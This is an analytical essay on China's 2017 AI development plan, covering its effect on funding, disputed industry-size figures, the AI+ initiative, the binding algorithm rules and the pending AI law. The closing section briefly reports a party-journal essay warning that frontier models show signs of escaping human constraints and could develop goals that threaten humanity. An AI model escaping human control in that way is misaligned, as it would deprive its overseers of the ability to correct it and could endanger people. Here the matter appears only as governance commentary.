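*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when American start-ups received 38%. The plan cannot explain most of that jump, because the State Council published it on 20 July and large investments take months to negotiate. Some investors may have acted earlier, since ministers had been talking about a national plan from March, but nobody outside the drafting process had read it by then.

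Zeng reported that private funding for China's AI industry fell from about 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019, and that 336 technology start-ups closed that year. This happened while the plan was in force and provinces were still issuing AI policies.

Sheehan nevertheless believes the plan had a "real material impact". He watched it unfold in China, where he talked to entrepreneurs, investors and students and saw a surge of start-ups and a major expansion of academic research. He concedes that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from an industry's existing momentum, and that officials sometimes use such policies to claim credit for what was happening anyway. Zeng gave more weight to this last possibility, arguing that private companies pursuing profit built China's AI industry and that the plan added hype. He cited a Deloitte report that said "90% or even 99%" of China's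 AI companies were fake, some of them set up to collect subsidies. That range is too loose to be an actual count, but it does show how little the "AI company" label had come to mean.

The plan probably influenced where public money went more than how much private money there was. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese governments created an average of 238 state venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. The plan made AI a new priority for these funds. Because they were more geographically spread out than private funds, they could also bring AI investment to inland regions that private investors ignored.

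### Counting the industry

China has already passed the plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry, according to the government's latest figures. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said in March 2026 that the core industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). This is three times the 2025 target and 20% above the 2030 target.

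| Year | Figure from the industry ministry or its institute | What they called it | Target for the core industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51 billion yuan | Core AI industry | None |
| 2020 | 303 billion yuan | AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Over 1.2 trillion yuan | Core AI industry in March 2026, AI industry in August | Over 400 billion yuan |

The earlier figures depend heavily on the definition used. Estimates for 2017 included iiMedia's 15 billion yuan and another of about 23 billion. Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) quoted a vice minister's figure of 51 billion yuan, which meant the core industry had to triple in a year to reach its 2020 target. Four months later, Xinhua (2021) carried a figure for 2020 of 303.1 billion yuan, twice the target, from the ministry's own research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications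 Technology. The institute also reported growth of 15.1%, which puts 2019 at about 263 billion yuan, five times the vice minister's figure, so the two were clearly counting different things.

On the narrower count, China probably missed the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan. According to the Global Times, the industry ministry said that the AI sector grew by 700% between 2019 and 2022. If it grew from the vice minister's figure of 51 billion yuan, it reached about 408 billion in 2022, passing the 2025 target three years early. At a steady rate, the sector would have doubled every year and reached about 102 billion yuan in 2020, about a third short of that year's target. Most of the forecasts for 2020 that Zeng collected were also well below the target.

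The 2025 result is more secure, but it is unclear what the figure covers. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the research institute put the whole "AI industry" at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% in a year, with applications making up 55%. The minister had used the same number for the core industry alone. Some applications may belong under the 2017 plan's separate, much larger target for related industries that use AI. Leaving out all applications would reduce the total to about 540 billion yuan, which would still pass the 2025 target but not reach the one for 2030. This is a strict test, since many application companies make AI their main product.

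Counts of AI companies vary in the same way. The vice minister put the number at more than 2,600 at the end of 2019, while an industry report cited by China Daily found only 1,454 in 2020.

### The technical goals

For 2020 the State Council wanted China's AI to be in step with advanced world levels, and many in the Communist Party believed that it was. SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition, and Chinese researchers published more AI papers than those of any other country. Singer and Sheehan argue that this confidence shaped policy. In their account, Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

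- In the "Go-Go Era", which lasted until early 2020, the science ministry led AI policy.
- In the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took over the leading role, and the state fined and investigated large technology companies.
- In the "Catch-Up Era", from late 2022 to early 2025, officials softened their approach to help companies compete, and the National Development and Reform Commission gained influence.
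- In the "Crossroads Era", since early 2025, AI companies have looked strong while the economy has looked weak, so leaders have reasons to move in both directions.

The third period began in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The release showed that China had fallen behind in generative AI, which was about to attract worldwide attention and investment. A month earlier, the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train large models. Singer and Sheehan judge that the first controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody knew this at the time, and later restrictions were tighter.

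In early 2025 DeepSeek, a small company connected to a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. DeepSeek was not on the national team, and China's leaders seem to have been as surprised as everyone else. It is hard to say how much the plan contributed to this success. The company presumably benefited from the universities and engineers that a decade of state support had helped produce, but no ministry had chosen it, and the plan's drafters had barely anticipated large language models.

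As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones, but they lead among models whose weights anyone can download. That lead is enough to meet the 2025 goal that some technologies and applications should be world-leading. The other 2025 goal, major breakthroughs in basic theory, is harder to judge because the State Council never defined a breakthrough. To meet the 2030 goal, China would have to lead the world overall.

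### AI+ and the new five-year plan

On 26 August 2025 the State Council issued a new AI policy, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI+" Initiative*. "AI+" means AI plus another sector, such as manufacturing or healthcare, and the name copies "Internet Plus". The policy's six priority areas are science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation.

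The State Council kept the form of the 2017 plan, with three dates and a long list of things for officials to encourage, but replaced the yuan targets with rates of adoption. In CSET's translation, smart devices and AI agents should have a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and by 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Sheehan asked several people, some with a background in Chinese law or policy, whether the 70% applied to the six areas or to the whole economy, and got different answers. He considers the targets close to impossible to meet and too vague to measure.

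AI+ contains relatively little on frontier research and does not present AGI as the source of the changes it promises, which fits poorly with Johnson's view of Beijing's strategy. Sheehan accepts that the emphasis on applications could hide a separate AGI effort, but thinks it more likely that applications are the real priority. The policy also includes a sentence on limiting job losses from AI, which Sheehan had not seen before in such a senior document. The National Development and Reform Commission wrote AI+, whereas the science ministry had been in charge of the 2017 plan.

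Sheehan doubts that AI+ will have as much effect as its predecessor because the two conditions for call-and-response have weakened. Government revenue was on track to fall to about 19% of the economy in 2025, from about 25% in 2015. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from around $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Fitting AI into a factory is also much harder than getting a restaurant to accept mobile payments. But he notes that the richest cities still have money, that the policy gives officials political cover to experiment, and that it may encourage courts and agencies to make more data available for training.

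Ministries have responded quickly. A policy for AI in energy came out within weeks, and in January eight government bodies published *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, covers the whole economy rather than AI alone. Provinces have again followed Beijing's lead. People's Daily's *China’s 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) found more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the 31 provincial outlines for the period, or about 45 each. This count is better evidence of what provincial leaders think Beijing wants to read than of what they will spend. Provinces also favour more industries than they did in 2017. According to China Policy's *how major provinces are deploying AI, robotics and low-altitude economies in 2026*, these now include "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other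 machines, and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft.

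## The plan's provisions on law, ethics and safety, and what followed

The plan has one paragraph on what could go wrong with AI, in the part on China's strategic situation. It lists four problems: changes in employment structure, shocks to law and social ethics, violations of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. (DigiChina translates the second as shocks to "legal and social theories", but 伦理 means ethics.) The State Council concluded that officials should take precautions early and keep AI development "safe, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

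The first of those words, *anquan* (安全), means both safety and security. It can describe a car that brakes in time, a network that hackers cannot enter, or a website free of banned political content. DigiChina's translators rendered the same phrase, 安全监管, as "safety supervision" in one section and "security supervision" in another. The double meaning makes it hard to judge the plan's promise that China would have a capacity for *anquan* assessment by 2025, because officials could build that capacity mainly to catch accidents, hacking or forbidden speech.

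### What the State Council asked for

Most of the detail is in the part on supporting measures, which has a section on laws and ethics "that promote the development of AI". The State Council wanted research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and the secure use of information. It also wanted a system for tracing problems and holding someone accountable, and clear rules on the "legal subject" of AI (人工智能法律主体). The term could mean the person or company that answers for a system, or it could raise the question of whether a system can have rights and duties of its own. DigiChina translates it as "main body of AI", which leaves out the legal meaning.

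The plan gave priority to safety regulations for self-driving cars and service robots because they were already fairly close to everyday use. The regulations were meant to lay "a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology", so regulation in this passage is largely a way to get products into use sooner.

On ethics, the State Council asked for a code of conduct for the people who research and design AI products, though DigiChina's English translation seems to apply the code to the products themselves. The State Council also wanted assessments of AI's potential harms and benefits, and plans for emergencies.

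The drafters named "robot alienation" (机器人异化) as a problem for countries to study together, but did not define it. The Chinese word for alienation is the one used for Marx's concept, in which something people have made gains power over them, so the drafters probably meant machines that stop serving human purposes. This is the plan's closest reference to what researchers now call loss of control.

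In a separate section on safety supervision and assessment, the State Council called for a monitoring and early-warning mechanism and for supervision at two levels (双层监管结构), with designers accountable for how they build a system and regulators watching how people use it. It also wanted ways to test a product's complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and economic impact, as well as a shared test platform and safety certification. Its first concern was jobs, and its longer-term concern was social ethics. In another section, it promised help for workers "made unemployed by AI" (因人工智能失业的人员), a phrase missing from DigiChina's translation.

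Triolo and Webster had these passages in mind when they called the plan foresighted. But the drafters left out much of what a regulator would need. The plan sets no threshold of risk or capability above which a developer must get approval or stop. It calls for tougher punishment of data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct, but specifies no penalties. It assigns a leading group on science and technology reform to promote legislation, but names no agency to enforce it. The State Council's Chinese text does not mention the Cyberspace Administration of China. It also does not mention recommendation feeds or faked videos, the subjects of China's first major binding rules on algorithms.

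Some of these gaps are normal in a planning document, since ministries and the legislature write the penalties. They do make the plan's legal promises easy to keep, at least on paper:

- By 2020, China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas".
- By 2025, it was to have an initial system of AI laws, regulations, norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI safety.
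- By 2030, the system was to be "more comprehensive".

The plan uses 法律, the word for laws passed by the legislature, in its goals for 2025 and 2030 but not in its goal for 2020.

### The science ministry's principles and norms

The science ministry started with ethics. In June 2019 an expert committee connected to it, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, published eight non-binding principles. They include respect for privacy, "secure/safe and controllable" AI and "agile governance", according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). The committee's name and the principles' preamble, which repeats the plan's opening line about AI changing human life and the world, show the plan's influence.

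That was enough to meet the ethical part of the 2020 goal, but there was less progress on regulation. Rules on online audio and video that took effect in January 2020 required labels on faked footage, but Sheehan's list of ten notable AI governance documents includes no binding regulation from before the end of 2021. The government could still say it had met the goal, because the plan qualified it with "initially" and "in some areas".

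In September 2021 the same committee issued ethical norms, under which humans should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. The introduction to the norms lists carrying out the plan as one of their purposes. Like the principles, they are guidance. The ministry also drafted a broader document on the ethics of science and technology, which the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in March 2022. It covers the internal ethics procedures that scientists and developers should use, and lists AI, life sciences and medicine as the three areas of particular concern.

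This work has continued slowly. In August 2026 a vice minister of industry said several cities were being organised to carry out AI ethics reviews, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The State Council had also asked for AI standards in 2017, though the count of nearly 200 indicates little about how strict they are.

### The binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration wrote most of the rules that companies have to obey.

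| Subject of the rules | In force | Some of the main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Promote "mainstream" values; let users turn off personalised recommendations; avoid excessive price discrimination; protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets |
| "Deep synthesis", or synthetic text, images, audio and video | January 2023 | Label content that might mislead the public; register users under their real names; prevent fake news |
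| Generative AI services for the public | August 2023 | Keep output within the content rules; improve the quality of training data; prevent discrimination |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in a file's metadata |

The first set of rules also created an algorithm registry, which the regulator reused for the next two sets. Companies must file any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, describe how they trained it and on which data, and submit an *anquan* self-assessment. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. At early meetings with companies, officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so the companies' representatives resorted to metaphors.

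The registry gives the state a form of the traceability and assessment that the plan called for, but its assessments are narrower than the plan's list. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised teams from the regulator audited language models with a strong focus on their responses to politically sensitive questions. Filings of generative AI services rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan take as a sign that the government was growing confident it could control the models' output.

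The rules also cover only part of the process that the State Council wanted to supervise. The plan's two-level supervision was meant to start with design, but the generative AI measures exempt systems that a company or laboratory develops without offering them to the public in China. A developer can therefore train and use a powerful model internally without filing it under these measures.

### Did the rules come from the plan?

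There is a good case that China's later rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI did not grow out of the plan. Sheehan traces the recommendation rules to a party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news and media apps, whose algorithms chose what each user saw. Party officials feared losing their power to set the public agenda. Journalists and academics then drew attention to the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food-delivery workers, and regulators added protections for them. The finished regulation does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". Worry about deepfakes led to the second set of rules, and ChatGPT led to the third. An outline on the rule of law from December 2020 was the first party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

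The agencies involved also changed. Singer and Sheehan call the Cyberspace Administration's role in the plan's early years "marginal", but it later took the lead, and the science ministry did not co-sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis.

The regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but not the plan. This is only weak evidence that the plan did not influence the rules. A Chinese agency needs a statute behind its rules, and the plan is not one, so the regulator would have cited those laws whether or not the plan influenced the rules.

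But the State Council had put AI regulation on a national timetable four years before the first of these rules, which is why Sheehan includes the plan in his list of governance documents. In 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, the same three words the plan uses. In Sheehan's view, a general instruction like this from Xi sets the direction and leaves policymakers to work out the details. The plan may have made it easier for any agency to propose AI rules, but this kind of influence is hard to document.

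The plan's influence is easier to see in the restrictions regulators decided not to impose. The April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required providers to guarantee that training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer of language models could do. Scholars published objections, and companies, Baidu in particular, lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, was much less restrictive. Sheehan describes the debate as a conflict between controlling information and leading in AI, a goal he traces to the 2017 plan. The National Development and Reform Commission was the second of seven bodies to sign the final measures, after the Cyberspace Administration.

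China would probably have introduced its rules on algorithmic feeds and deepfakes even without the plan. The plan's industrial goals seem to have shaped the generative AI rules more than its section on safety did.

### The 2025 promises

By the end of 2025 China had, on any reasonable reading, an initial system of AI regulations. Whether it also had AI laws depends on how much weight one gives to a single article on AI, which the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Much of this resembles the plan's own headings, and the article puts no new duties on companies.

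Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is more positive. In an interview for Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), he said the new provisions gave a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. But he named gaps he thought lawmakers should fill in the next three to five years. One was the division of liability between developers, providers and users, which the State Council had wanted researchers to work on in 2017. Another was the low rank of the existing rules, and he wanted algorithm filing and safety assessment moved from ministry regulations into higher law.

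Self-driving cars were supposed to be regulated first, but they too have had to wait for a national statute. Some local governments made their own rules. In August 2026, the legislature was still reviewing a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that included a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

The promise of a capacity to assess and control AI safety is the hardest to judge. China plainly has this capacity for political content, but its work on severe risks from advanced systems began late. Singer and Sheehan write that "AI safety" in China had largely meant content control until senior academics close to the government began to discuss catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. In July 2024 the party leadership called for the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The State Council had asked for almost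 the same thing seven years earlier, so the party evidently did not think such a system had been built.

Around the start of 2025, sixteen companies announced safety commitments similar to those that developers from several countries had made in Seoul in May 2024. In February, the China AI Safety and Development Association launched alongside an international summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible. China has since pursued technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, all of which have some precedent in the plan. These are real steps, but the commitments are voluntary, and the founding of an association in 2025 is weak evidence that China had a national capacity that year.

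### The general AI law

As of December 2026, China has no general AI law. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft for the legislature. Scholars soon wrote their own proposal, which DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) examines. The government then postponed the law while Chinese companies tried to catch up with OpenAI, and added to the existing rules instead.

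Zhi defends the delay, arguing that narrow rules can respond to actual problems, while a general law written too early would be full of empty principles. He would wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the current rules work. His position is reasonable, though AI changes so quickly that those conditions could justify waiting indefinitely.

The law returned to the official agenda in 2026. The State Council's legislative plan for the year, published on 11 May, calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan, published the same day, is more cautious. It calls for the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and says lawmakers will review a bill if circumstances allow. At the end of July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up work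 on the law, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported. He said the commission wanted AI to develop both quickly and steadily.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, repeated the promise. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, together with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. It would also set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Covering the whole life cycle resembles the 2017 plan's idea of supervising AI from design to use, and could close the gap left by the exemption for unreleased systems. Wang gave no date for a draft, and faster work on a bill has been official policy since at least May, so the announcement is evidence of the government's intent more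 than of progress on the bill.

### Global governance and loss of control

China has been more active abroad. It released an action plan on international AI ethics at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. People's Daily Online's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that countries are to act on it according to their own conditions, which leaves much to each government. The National Development and Reform Commission published a cooperation plan the same day. Its safety items, printed in Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), include sharing information on cyber threats and research into making AI more explainable and transparent. A World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai in 2026. The State Council had called for international AI organisations in the 2017 plan, in a section on attracting resources for innovation.

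Loss of control is now discussed more frankly than "robot alienation" was. On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global governance by Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website published a shorter version that kept this passage, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

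The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. Qing gives more space to deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and export controls by "certain countries". The essay appeared in a party journal and is not a regulation, and none of China's binding AI rules so far is mainly about this danger. But Qing also writes that traditional methods of technical assessment struggle to predict what the most advanced AI agents will be able to do, which bears directly on the plan's promise for 2025.
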